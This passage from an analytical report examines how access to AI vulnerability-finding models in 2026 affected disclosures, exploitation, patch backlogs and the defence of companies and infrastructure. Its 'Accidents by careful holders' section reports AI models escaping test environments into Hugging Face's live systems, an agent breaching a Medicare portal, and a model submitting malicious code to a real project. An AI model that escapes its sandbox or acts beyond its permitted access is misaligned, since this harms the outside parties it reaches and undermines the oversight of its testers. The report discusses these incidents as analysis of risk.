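| Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks | 2.1 times |

"High-impact" is a fairly loose label here, covering any flaw whose potential damage scores above the median for all CVEs. Still, the figures are good evidence that the firms were not just reporting trivial bugs to raise their totals.

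The Glasswing firms were also not clearing out old reports. A vendor reserves a CVE number when it accepts a report or confirms a flaw, and publishes the record later. For these firms, the median wait between reservation and publication fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited more than three months did not change relative to the Chinese firms.

### How much of the rise came from Mythos Preview

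The Chinese firms also lacked Anthropic's ordinary models, including Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. When Mosk allowed for a separate effect from February onwards, the increase he attributed to Mythos Preview fell from about 120% to 63%. The lower figure is probably an underestimate, because the launch partners already had Mythos Preview in March, and the calculation attributes that month's increase to Opus 4.6.

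The firms' own security teams account for only about a third of the rise. The number of flaws they found rose from about 4 a month per firm to 32. Reports from outsiders tripled, from 18 to 54, and most of the increase came from people who had not been credited with finding a flaw in 2024. Some of these people may have worked for other Glasswing partners, but independent researchers had no access to the model and may have used public ones. Public models probably don't explain the whole increase, because they would have helped outsiders find many more flaws in Chinese products too, and the number found there rose by only about a quarter.

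Mosk also compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large firms outside China, such as Intel, Adobe and SAP. The increase in this comparison was only about 40%, and the statistical evidence for it was weaker. He had to end the comparison in May because some of the 26 may have joined the programme in June. The shorter period seems to explain most of the difference from the main result. The increase measured against Chinese firms was also modest at first, with 27% in the first month of access and 68% in the second.

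The 40% may also be too low, because the 26 firms in the comparison group include the internet company Cloudflare, which was already using Mythos Preview according to Anthropic's May update on the programme. Including a user in that group makes the model's effect look smaller. Access very probably increased disclosures, but the size of the increase is uncertain, and the 120% partly reflects help from other AI models.

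### What attackers did

To see whether attackers used these flaws, Mosk checked two public lists of known exploited flaws, one kept by the US agency CISA and one by the security company VulnCheck. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. After the launch, that share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms' share.

Most of this fall in the share of flaws exploited comes from the rise in the number disclosed. Suppose a company discloses 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14 of them, or 1.4%. If it discloses 2,200 with a new model and attackers still exploit 14, the share drops by 55%, to 0.6%, but customers face as many exploited flaws as before.

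The actual counts fit this explanation. Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms together disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. These counts are so small that the number exploited could have fallen by two thirds or risen by nearly 40% relative to the large non-Chinese firms.

The lack of a clear rise is mildly reassuring, because every disclosure tells attackers about a flaw. Security researchers published working exploit code for about the same share of the Glasswing firms' flaws as before, and because there were more flaws, attackers had much more code to copy. A widely used system for predicting how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw also scored the new flaws about the same as the old ones. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited time and pick the most rewarding targets. Automated systems like exploit_agent could make time less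 of a limit.

Mosk's results on zero-days come closest to testing whether defenders are finding flaws before attackers do. The share of Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers were already exploiting at disclosure fell by about 70% relative to Chinese firms and about 60% relative to the large non-Chinese firms. But this fall is also partly automatic, because companies often learn of a zero-day when somebody notices an attack, while code scans mostly find flaws that nobody is exploiting. Adding hundreds of flaws found by scanning therefore lowers the zero-day share even if attackers have as many zero-days as before.

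If early access were taking zero-days away from attackers, the number of zero-days should fall, but Mosk could not detect a fall. The Glasswing firms have only about four zero-days a month. If that dropped to three, the six-month total would be 18 instead of 24, and chance alone would produce a total that low about one time in eight. Attackers had also prepared most of the zero-days they used between April and September before the programme began, so any benefit would take time to appear.

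The partners fixed many flaws that attackers were not using. Fixing them would prevent attacks only if attackers would later have found some of them.

### Why repairs look both fast and slow

Mosk found no sign that the extra discoveries slowed repairs. He used records from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to vendors and notes the date of each report. Relative to other vendors, the Glasswing firms took no longer than before to fix these flaws, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. He also found that the groups that package Linux software and pass fixes on to users still shipped a fix for a typical Glasswing flaw within a day of its disclosure.

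These findings seem to conflict with the large backlog Anthropic reports. By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated as high or critical severity. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month for his 13 firms. Even allowing for the other partners, the organisations were finding flaws far faster than they were disclosing them.

Mosk measured repair times only for flaws that somebody had fixed and disclosed, so his average could stay the same while a backlog grew. Suppose a company normally fixes 100 flaws a month, each within a month of hearing about it. A model then finds 1,000 flaws a month, and the company doubles its repairs to 200, still finishing each one within a month of starting. If the company records a flaw only when it starts work on it, the average repair time doesn't change, even though 800 more flaws join the queue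 every month. Mosk himself suggests that repair may be the bottleneck for flaws that firms have not yet disclosed.

Disclosure counts based on CVEs can also leave out many successful repairs. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. Only three of the 271 warranted a CVE, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"*. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, but Mosk's data contain no Cloudflare flaws for April and May.

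The backlog is easier to see in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Volunteers maintain much of this software. Anthropic has scanned it itself and publishes running totals. The May figures below come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, the September figures from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), and the November figures from Anthropic (2026) and Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

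| | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,560 | 5,087 |
| Patched, according to Anthropic's dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger | – | 202 | 217 |

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, calculated from the ledger in September that about 10% of the findings had reached a maintainer and under 1% had been fixed. The dashboard's higher count would put the share fixed at 1.6%, and Garrity pointed out that Anthropic's two sets of records did not match.

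The percentages are low mainly because people are slow to check the findings. By November, outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the nearly 38,000 findings. Many of the rest may be duplicates or false alarms, so the figures don't show that 99% of known flaws remain open. A fairer measure is the share of reported flaws with a patch, which was about 12% in November.

Even so, repair was slow. In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches: it had sent many reports recently, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. The first reason no longer explains why the oldest reports lack patches. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of the flaws reported by then had no known patch more than five months later. Anthropic also said that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that average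 presumably leaves out flaws still waiting for a patch, as Mosk's repair times do.

Maintainers also have to handle wrong or exaggerated reports. Daniel Stenberg of curl received 45 reports through Project Glasswing, Poireault writes. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were confirmed as low severity. Anthropic puts the share of valid findings at 94.2%. Curl's code may be unusually well checked, but the two figures also measure different things. The firms Anthropic hired to review findings count one as valid even if someone has already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. Many reports now go to maintainers without that review.

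Claude also tends to overrate severity. In Garrity's comparison of flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that high. If the partners' flaws were overrated to the same degree, about 5,600 of the 10,000 would be serious, which is still a very large number to find in a month or so.

### Who was left out

The launch partners were all based in the United States, and JPMorganChase was the only bank among them. European banks without access had to rely on weaker tools, and the French developer Mistral began building its own model in response. Small organisations everywhere also had no access, nor did the independent researchers who look for flaws in companies' software and often earn rewards for reporting them.

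Mosk followed 7,237 of these outside researchers. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it than expected from the trend among other researchers. They reported about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese companies' software. They were no more likely to stop work altogether. Their finds in Glasswing software had already been drifting down in 2025, so the shift may have begun before the launch, and competition from Mythos Preview may explain only part of it.

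It is harder to measure how much exclusion harmed a bank or a small company. Most of the software a bank writes for itself never appears in CVE records. JPMorganChase, which had the model from the start, had no recorded flaws in Mosk's data between January 2024 and September 2026. His study therefore provides a lot of evidence about companies that sell software but almost none about those that mainly use it.

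Foreign organisations with access could also lose it. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out that the US order in June cut off businesses and government users in allied countries without warning or contractual remedy. They conclude that a country which relies on foreign models for its defence has a serious weakness, but that this will matter more in future than it does now, because most successful break-ins still exploit basic security failings. Few countries can afford to train a leading model, so Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that the others negotiate guaranteed access, run models on their own hardware and keep open-weight models as a fallback.

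### The case for narrow access

Anthropic started with few organisations mainly because it lacked safeguards strong enough for a general release. It also chose organisations whose software many others depend on, so these organisations' fixes reach many people who never had the model. For most of the partners it added in June, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

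Fewer users also means fewer ways for the model to leak. If each organisation has a 0.5% chance of letting an outsider in each month (an invented figure), the monthly chance that at least one does is 22% with 50 organisations and 63% with 200. This is a realistic worry, because the Discord group got in on the first day through one contractor.

The repair backlog is another argument against wider access. If maintainers already can't keep up, giving thousands more people a tool that finds flaws could overwhelm them with reports. By May, when Anthropic had sent maintainers fewer than 2,000 reports, several had asked it to slow down.

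### The case for wide access

This last argument applies mainly to shared software. A hospital or manufacturer that scans its own code doesn't add to a volunteer's workload, and nobody else is likely to scan that code for it. Companies can also fix their own software faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool based on its public models, organisations used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. That was over 20 times the number of open-source patches Anthropic had recorded by then.

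Claude Security's results also suggest that organisations without Mythos could do a lot with public models, though so could attackers.

A narrow programme also loses its value as attackers catch up. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. If attackers got comparable models within 6 to 12 months, an organisation that waited most of that time for access would have little time left for repairs.

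On this evidence, it made sense to give the model first to the makers of the most widely used software, but the case for restricting it to that group weakened every month. Organisations that run essential services and write some of their own software probably lost the most by waiting for access.

### What changed in June and October

Anthropic didn't publish the names of the organisations it added in June, so Mosk could not study them directly. Disclosures by firms outside his Glasswing group rose sharply in the following months. Oracle, for example, went from disclosing 67 flaws a month in April and May to more than 700 between June and September. But when Mosk treated all 26 large non-Chinese firms as if they had joined in June, the average increase was about 34% and could have been due to chance. If only a few of them joined, this method would understate the effect of access.

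By October, Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws in open-source software. On 8 October it launched OSS Scanner, a free service for open-source projects that ask for it. Maintainers receive reports with proposed fixes (Gooding, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*), but they have to check the findings themselves.

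Between early September and 2 November, the number of reports Anthropic had sent to maintainers roughly doubled, while the number of patches on its dashboard rose by half. It had sent 3,225 of the reports directly, without the usual outside review. Garrity argues that Anthropic is passing the work of checking them to the volunteers it promised to help. But maintainers choose whether to use the scanning service, and those who know the code can often judge a report faster than a hired reviewer. A proposed fix also saves them work if it is correct. The service had existed for less than a month when Anthropic published these figures, so they don't show whether it will lead to more repairs.

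### Accidents by careful holders

Well-meaning organisations can still do harm with these models by accident. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the models with reduced safeguards in an environment it believed was sealed off. The models obtained passwords or similar credentials, found a previously unknown flaw and got out.

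Much of the press coverage described the models as having gone rogue. Woodward and Rogoyski reject this description because it distracts from the decisions people made. OpenAI's staff had told the models to find routes through a computer system, switched off safeguards and not isolated the system properly.

An OpenAI agent also breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor. In July, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during an AISI test. AISI reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. The model had internet access, and the testers had turned off its cyber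 safeguards.

OpenAI and AISI are among the most experienced users of such models, so vetting who holds them is not enough to prevent accidents. Testers usually remove safeguards, which makes the barrier around the test especially important. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that regulators pay too much attention to developers' release terms and too little to how people run the models. Newer models may also be easier to contain. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Anthropic found Mythos 5.2 less prone to escape from its test environment.

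### Attackers mostly lacked such models

Mosk's data end in the autumn of 2026, before anyone could download a model comparable to Mythos 5. Until then, attackers mostly had to use weaker open-weight models or commercial models whose safeguards hindered them. Mosk therefore measured how much defenders did before most attackers had started searching for flaws at the same speed. He could not test whether the partners fixed the flaws that an attacker with a Mythos-class model would find.

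That test became possible in November, when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. If the head start worked, attackers should now find fewer usable flaws in the partners' products than in similar products whose makers had no early access. But many of those makers have since gained access, so the comparison will depend heavily on Chinese and Russian firms, which can also use Kimi for defence. When attackers exploit a flaw in a Chinese product, the first public evidence typically appears about 175 days after the flaw is disclosed, so useful results are unlikely before the middle of 2027.

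## What faster exploitation means for companies

Attackers were already exploiting flaws faster each year before anyone could download a Mythos-class model. Most statistics cover 2025, so they can't measure the effect of such models, but they show how well companies were coping when the models arrived.

### Zero-days in use

Google's analysts counted 100 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025 (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026, *Look What You Made Us Patch*). The counts combine Google's own research with outside reports the analysts considered reliable, and include only attacks that somebody detected and disclosed. The rise from 78 to 90 is small enough to be chance.

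Google publishes its zero-day count after the year ends, so it has no total for 2026 yet. The closest monthly figure is Mosk's count for the 13 Glasswing firms, which together had about four zero-days a month. At the 2025 rate, Google would count seven or eight a month across all vendors. A 2026 total above about 120 would be hard to explain as chance.

Of the 90 zero-days in 2025, 43 were in products made for businesses, the highest number and share Google has recorded. Twenty-one of those were in security and networking products. Equipment such as firewalls has to be exposed to the internet, and most of it can't run the monitoring software that companies install on laptops and servers. Google therefore thinks it missed some attacks on these devices.

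Charrier and colleagues linked nine of the zero-days to criminals, up from five in 2024 but below the ten in 2023. These are counts of flaws rather than victims. In 2025, attackers using the Clop name broke into Oracle's E-Business Suite, which companies use to run their finances and operations, weeks before Oracle had a patch. They then sent extortion emails to executives at many organisations. That campaign adds at most two flaws to the total, however many companies it hit.

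### How break-ins begin

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* attributes 31% of breaches to exploited flaws, up from 20% a year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. Stolen passwords accounted for 13%, and for the first time in the report's 19 years they were not the most common cause. Verizon pools cases from its own investigators, other response firms, police and industry. The report covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, according to Information Security Buzz (2026).

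Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, gives a similar share, 32%, in *M-Trends 2026* (2026), based on break-ins its staff investigated. But in two surveys of ransomware victims, exploited flaws are not the most common cause. In Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), they lost first place after three years. In Proofpoint's *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* (2026), the leading cause is a malicious link. Proofpoint questioned 953 security staff in 12 countries, according to クラウド Watch's *日本企業の7割がランサムウェア感染の経験あり、支払っても約4割が追加要求に直面* (2026).

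| Publisher | Cases | Period | How the attacks began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | Breaches pooled from many organisations | November 2024 to October 2025 | Exploited flaws 31%, stolen passwords 13% |
| Mandiant | Its own investigations, where it could identify the cause | 2025 | Exploited flaws 32%, deceptive phone calls 11%, another group's earlier break-in 10%, stolen passwords 9% |
| Sophos | 2,158 IT and security leaders at organisations hit by ransomware | The year before the survey | Exploited flaws no longer first |
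| Proofpoint | Security staff who reported ransomware incidents | Published in 2026 | Malicious link 47% |

Investigators who examine the affected computers are usually more reliable than managers answering a questionnaire, but Mandiant's investigators see only victims who hire the firm. Ransomware also differs from other attacks. In Mandiant's ransomware cases, the attackers most often (30%) got their access from another group that had already broken in. That group may have used a software flaw, a password or a malicious link.

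AI probably doesn't explain the rise in Verizon's figure, because the data predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws, as Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out. Mandiant likewise doesn't consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI.

Most breaches still begin without an exploited flaw, which limits how much a better tool for finding flaws can add by itself. If breaches that begin with an exploited flaw doubled and all others stayed the same, the total number of breaches in Verizon's data would rise by 31%, and exploited flaws would account for 47% of the new total.

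### From patch to attack

Google measures time to exploit from the release of a patch to the first known attack. The average was 63 days in 2018 and has since turned negative, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Positive Technologies' *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026) gives the latest figure as minus seven days, which means the first known attack came, on average, a week before the patch.

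Patching is still worthwhile even if attacks come a week before the patch on average, because a few very early attacks can make the average negative when most come after the patch. If attackers first exploit nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it, the average is minus seven days, yet a firm that patches within four days avoids attacks on nine of the ten. The average also leaves out the great majority of flaws, which nobody attacks.

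A published patch also attracts attackers who didn't know about the flaw. They can search just the lines that changed instead of the whole program, and the vendor's notice usually lists the affected versions and the possible damage. The exploit_agent system that Google Threat Intelligence Group described in November automated much of this work.

Two flaws from 2025 fit this pattern. Mandiant reports that at least four groups probably exploited a flaw in SAP's NetWeaver business software before the patch, and that six more groups exploited it afterwards. For a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint, the numbers were at least two before and three after. Part of the difference may be because investigators look harder once a flaw is public.

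### From patch to installation

To fix a flaw, a company has to find every machine that runs the affected product, test the fix, schedule downtime, install the fix and check that it worked. Verizon studied how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with flaws that the US government lists as known to be under attack. CyberScoop reports that the organisations completely fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% in 2024. The median time to fix one completely rose from 32 days to 43.

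*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes data that the security company Qualys supplied to Verizon. Qualys counts each flaw on each machine as a separate case. 35% of cases were still open 28 days after the flaw entered the government's catalogue, up from 27% in 2024. The median time to close a case stayed at nine days. This is much shorter than Verizon's 43 days, probably because Verizon counts a flaw as completely fixed only when the last affected machine has the patch.

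The number of cases grew by 78% in 2025, to 527 million. Abbasi's figures imply that companies closed about 59% more cases within 28 days than the year before, but that the number still open after 28 days more than doubled. Abbasi argues that patching by hand has reached its limit and that firms need automation. Qualys sells security tools, so it benefits from that conclusion. Its customers are also probably better at patching than firms that don't track their flaws at all.

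Suppose a firm takes 30 days to install an urgent patch on all its machines. If exploits appear 60 days after the patch is released, the firm finishes a month early and would gain nothing by working faster. If they appear after 3 days, the firm is exposed for 27 days.

| Exploit appears | Days exposed if installation takes 30 days | If it takes 15 days | If it takes 2 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days after the patch | 0 | 0 | 0 |
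| 3 days after the patch | 27 | 12 | 0 |
| 7 days before the patch | 37 | 22 | 9 |

If exploits for four flaws each appeared after three days, the firm would be exposed for 108 days a year, provided the periods didn't overlap. Assuming, for illustration, a 0.5% chance of a break-in on each exposed day, the firm would have a 42% chance of a break-in through these flaws that year. Installing fixes in 15 days would halve that to 21%. A firm that can't install a fix that quickly can sometimes switch off the affected feature or disconnect it from the internet until the fix is installed.

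More patches make it harder to install each one quickly. A team that can test and install 20 updates a month keeps up if it receives 15. If it starts receiving 30, the queue grows by ten a month and reaches 60 after half a year, which is three months' work. Customers still have this queue even if vendors issue fixes as promptly as the Glasswing partners did.

Companies have somewhat less patching work than the number of flaws suggests, because vendors often bundle fixes. One monthly Windows update can repair hundreds of flaws. But a larger update changes more code and can break more things, so companies have more to test. They can cope by first patching the few flaws that attackers are likely to use. Qualys' best customers do this before the government lists a flaw. In 2025, they and other customers closed 30% more cases before listing than the year before, but the share of all cases closed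 this early fell from 16.6% to 12.1%.

### A large firm, a small firm and a supplier

A large firm with its own security team can install urgent fixes quickly and watch its network at night. But it also has thousands of machines, and some may be missing from its records, as was the application through which intruders entered Equifax. Because the firm can pay a large ransom, a criminal might decide it is worth using a zero-day against it. Models that are better at finding flaws would therefore hurt the firm mainly by making well-planned attacks more likely to succeed.

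Criminals usually hit small firms because the firms happen to be exposed. Cyber Readiness Institute's *2026 Verizon Cyber Report* (2026) quotes Verizon as saying that many such attacks have little to do with the victim's industry or revenue. In 38% of cases the victim had compromised passwords, and in 29% it had unpatched flaws in internet-facing equipment. Sophos reports that organisations with 100 to 250 employees are falling further behind larger ones at stopping ransomware before it encrypts their data. Cheap automated attacks are the main danger for small firms. But a small firm may have few unusual systems, so it can let most of its software update automatically or pay a cloud provider to patch it.

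A software supplier's security can also affect companies whose own security is good. Third parties played some part in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's 2026 data, up 60% from the year before, according to a Verizon summary for small businesses. Mandiant's figure is 5%, but it counts only cases where the attacker entered through another organisation's accounts or systems. Charrier and colleagues also warn of a slower danger. In 2025, spies linked to China stole valuable files from technology companies. These may have included source code, which the spies could search for new flaws to use against those companies' customers.

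Suppliers may also spend too little on security, because customers bear much of the loss. Take a supplier with a 2% yearly chance of a serious breach that would cost it $5 million and cost each of its 200 customers $200,000. The expected loss is $100,000 a year for the supplier and $800,000 for the customers. An improvement that costs $300,000 a year and halves the risk would cut the total expected loss by $450,000 a year, but the supplier's share by only $50,000. The improvement makes sense for the supplier only if customers demand it, pay for it or can recover their losses from the supplier.

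### How to estimate the losses

The usual starting point is simple multiplication:

expected yearly loss = number of attempts × chance that each succeeds × loss per success

A firm that faces 200 serious attacks a year, each with a 0.1% chance of succeeding and costing it $2 million, can expect to lose an average of $400,000 a year. If AI doubles the number of attacks, the expected loss rises to $800,000. If faster exploits also raise the chance of success to 0.15%, it reaches $1.2 million.

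AI most clearly increases the number of attempted attacks, because it supplies labour that criminals used to lack. Attacks are also more likely to succeed when exploits arrive before patches. There is less reason to expect a big change in the loss from each successful attack, since AI doesn't increase the victim's wealth. *The Evolution of Ransomware in 2026* (Sivesind, 2026) reports that, in Sophos' survey, ransom demands and payments fell sharply while recovery costs rose.

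SaferAI, a French non-profit, published a more detailed set of risk models in December 2025. Its researchers divided nine kinds of attack into steps and estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much harm they do. The estimates came from human experts and from AI models playing experts, both of which had to infer real-world effects from scores on hacking tests. Like Landolt and colleagues' game, the method helps show which assumptions matter most, but the totals are only as reliable as the guesses behind them.

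Insurers have records of actual losses. Coalition, which mainly insures small and medium-sized businesses, reported that hijacked email accounts and fraudulent payments made up 60% of its claims in 2024, and that the average ransomware claim was $292,000. Faster exploits would have little direct effect on most of this email and payment fraud. However, claims data leave out uninsured firms and are of little use for predicting a kind of attack that hasn't happened yet.

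Insurers also worry about many customers being breached at once. If 1,000 insured firms each have an independent 1% chance of a breach each year, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will almost never see more than twenty. If all 1,000 use the same product and one flaw exposes them all once a century, the average is still ten claims a year, but the insurer has to pay 1,000 claims in a single year. A Mythos-class model that finds flaws in popular products could make such years more frequent.

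The number of ransomware victims had not visibly jumped by the middle of 2026. The security company Halcyon counted 1,988 attacks that gangs publicly claimed between April and June, 5.7% fewer than in the previous quarter (Lagonsin, 2026, *Ransomware attacks speed up as hackers use AI tools*). This count is rough, because gangs sometimes lie and often don't name victims who pay quickly. It also ends before attackers could download Kimi K3.1 Pro.

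Surveys of security managers mainly measure their expectations. In early 2026, Halcyon commissioned a survey of 100 American security leaders. Only 6% thought AI had improved their defences. Ninety per cent rated their security products as sufficient or mostly sufficient, although 49% had suffered moderate to significant disruption from ransomware. With 100 respondents, a figure near 50% could be off by about ten points through chance alone.

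### The claim that AI is linked to 84% of ransomware attacks

CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (14 October 2026) widely publicized a figure from the security company Semperis. The article's first sentence is more careful than its headline and refers to 84% of surveyed victims. Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* (2026) uses stronger wording, stating that 84% of attacks "weaponized AI in some way".

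The polling company Censuswide questioned 1,200 IT and security professionals in nine countries during the first half of 2026. THE Journal's *Ransomware Attacks Move Beyond Enterprise Systems to Theaten Employees' Families* (2026) notes that the survey included only organisations whose business a ransomware attack had disrupted. According to the article, 40% reported an AI-based attack, and 44% reported that attackers had exploited their organisation's own AI systems.

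The 44% doesn't show that criminals used AI, because a person can trick or misuse a company's chatbot without any AI of their own. Only the 40% is relevant to whether AI helps attackers, and it reflects what respondents believed. Professional investigators often can't tell whether an intruder used AI, as Bitdefender's analysis of the 3AM case showed, and most victims have less evidence.

The survey also counted organisations, not attacks, and 69% of respondents had been targeted more than once in a year. A company that suffered five attacks and thought one involved AI would count fully towards the 84%. Respondents were not asked whether the attacks would have failed without AI.

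Other answers raise doubts about how respondents understood the questions. For example, 19% of victims reported a physical intrusion, which would be surprising because gangs mostly commit this crime from abroad. Semperis reports that the share of victims who paid fell from 78% in 2024 to 69% in 2025 and 59% in 2026, but it changed how it chose respondents this year, so the latest fall may not be real.

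In the first half of 2026, two-fifths of surveyed victims of disruptive ransomware thought the attackers had used AI. In a separate Proofpoint survey, 65% of victims said AI had made the attack more effective. These results suggest that the belief is common, but they rely on victims' impressions and don't establish that attackers used AI.

### Defences that work against an unknown flaw

A company can't patch a flaw that its vendor doesn't know about, but it can make the flaw harder to exploit, limit where an intruder can go, detect the intrusion and recover from it. Of these measures, making exploitation harder has the best experimental evidence. In the *ExploitGym* tests, standard protections stopped about three-quarters of the working exploits from the two best models, even though the flaws were still unpatched.

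In 2023, the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' answers to questions about security with their claims. Firms that had removed or locked down unneeded functions were about five times less likely to suffer an incident. Firms that strictly controlled administrators' accounts were nearly three times less likely to suffer one, and firms with software that detects intruders on individual computers were half as likely. Careful firms tend to do all these things, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of each.

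**Separated networks** limit how much an intruder can reach. According to a 2018 report by a committee of the US House of Representatives, the intruders at Equifax entered through one web application, found passwords stored there and used them to reach 48 unrelated databases. Barriers between those systems would have limited the theft whether or not the original flaw was known. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) recommends isolating in particular the software that runs many virtual servers on one machine, because an attacker who controls it can lock them all at once. Separation doesn't stop every attack. GPT-6 Astra got through the stronger controls in AISI's Zero Energy range, although nobody was there to respond.

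**Limiting each account's privileges** to what its owner needs reduces what an attacker can do with a stolen account. In 2025, Mandiant investigated a Chinese espionage group that used zero-days in remote-access equipment, took passwords from the equipment's settings and moved on to backup and management systems. Narrower accounts would have made those passwords less useful. The evidence for this measure comes mostly from such cases and from insurance data. A flaw that gives an attacker full control of a machine can bypass the limits on that machine.

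**Tested backups.** Maersk recovered from NotPetya partly because a power cut in Ghana had disconnected one server, which held an intact copy of the company's directory of users and computers. Ransomware gangs now look for backups and delete them before encrypting anything, so Mandiant advises keeping copies that the main network cannot alter and rehearsing recovery in a separate environment. Only half of the victims in Semperis' survey had a dedicated backup of the system that manages their accounts. Backups also can't undo data theft, which 65% of organisations in Proofpoint's survey suffered.

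**Detection.** In 2025, 52% of the organisations Mandiant investigated discovered the break-in themselves, up from 43% in 2024. In ransomware cases, victims learned of the break-in from the attackers 44% of the time, slightly more often than they discovered it themselves. Intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days, or 122 days in espionage cases. Those using BRICKSTORM, a stealthy program, stayed an average of 393 days, so a company that deletes its records after 90 days could not trace how they got in.

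Of the ransomware victims Semperis surveyed, 49% said they had used AI successfully to detect or respond to attacks, and 23% said their AI tools had failed. This sample is biased against the tools because it excludes organisations where the tools stopped the ransomware before it disrupted anything. Attackers' speed may become the bigger problem. When one criminal group broke in and passed its access to another, the median handover took 22 seconds in 2025, down from more than eight hours in 2022. A company that leaves a minor alert until the morning may therefore give a ransomware gang all night to work.

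## What it means for power, water, hospitals and banks

Power stations, water utilities and hospitals often can't update their machines or restore them from a backup as quickly as most companies can, and people may get hurt while the systems are down. Besides office computers, many use operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. The most common kind is the programmable logic controller (PLC), a small, sturdy computer that reads sensors many times a second and switches pumps, valves or circuit breakers in response.

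### Equipment that is hard to patch

NIST, the US standards agency, puts the working life of industrial control equipment at 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office computers. Many plants keep it longer, sometimes after the manufacturer has stopped supporting it. Once support ends, new flaws stay open until somebody replaces the device, no matter how early defenders find them. Even supported products don't always get a patch. In 2021, the manufacturer Rockwell Automation disclosed a flaw that could let an attacker change the settings of its Logix controllers, and responded with protective measures instead of a patch. It renewed the warning in March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Hospitals have the same problem with scanners and drug pumps. In 2022, the FBI cited an estimate that 53% of connected devices in hospitals had known critical flaws.

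Where a patch exists, installing it usually means restarting the controller, so the equipment has to be stopped or run by hand. Operators also have to test the patch carefully, because a faulty update to a boiler's controls can be dangerous. Many plants therefore wait for scheduled maintenance. If a plant stops once a year and patches come out at random times, it installs them an average of six months after release.

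Faster exploits make proportionally less difference to such a plant than to an office, because the plant is already exposed for months. If exploits appear 60 days after a patch, the plant is exposed for an average of 127 days per flaw. If they appear after three days, the average rises to 180 days, about 40% more. The same change takes an office that installs patches within 30 days from no exposure to 27 days.

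Many older controllers accept commands from any machine that can reach them, without a password. An attacker doesn't need an exploit for these, so a model that finds new flaws gives the attacker little extra help. These controllers are protected mainly by being isolated from the internet and the office network, and operators don't always know when that isolation has failed. CISA (2026) warned water utilities about cellular modems that staff, vendors or contractors had installed for remote access, which may not appear in any records and which routine scans can miss.

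A contractor often sets up equipment the same way for many utilities. The FBI and the US Environmental Protection Agency noticed such similarities among the victims of a wave of attacks in July 2026, as they reported in *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers*. An attacker who has worked out one customer's set-up can repeat the attack on the others.

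### From a break-in to physical damage

An intruder who controls an office computer can encrypt its files immediately, but one who controls a programmable logic controller (PLC), the kind of computer that runs industrial equipment, must first find out what it does. The PLC may hold thousands of numbered values, most of them irrelevant, and its program may quickly overwrite any value the intruder changes. Plants also have relief valves that open under pressure whatever the computers do, and separate safety controllers that shut a process down when its readings become dangerous.

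In December 2015, Russian military hackers who had spent months inside Ukrainian power companies' networks remotely opened circuit breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. Staff restored the supply within about six hours, largely by going to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. In 2017, intruders at a Saudi petrochemical plant reached the safety controllers, but a mistake in their code made the controllers shut the plant down, which led investigators to the intrusion. In both cases, the attackers were specialists with plenty of time, but the physical effects were brief.

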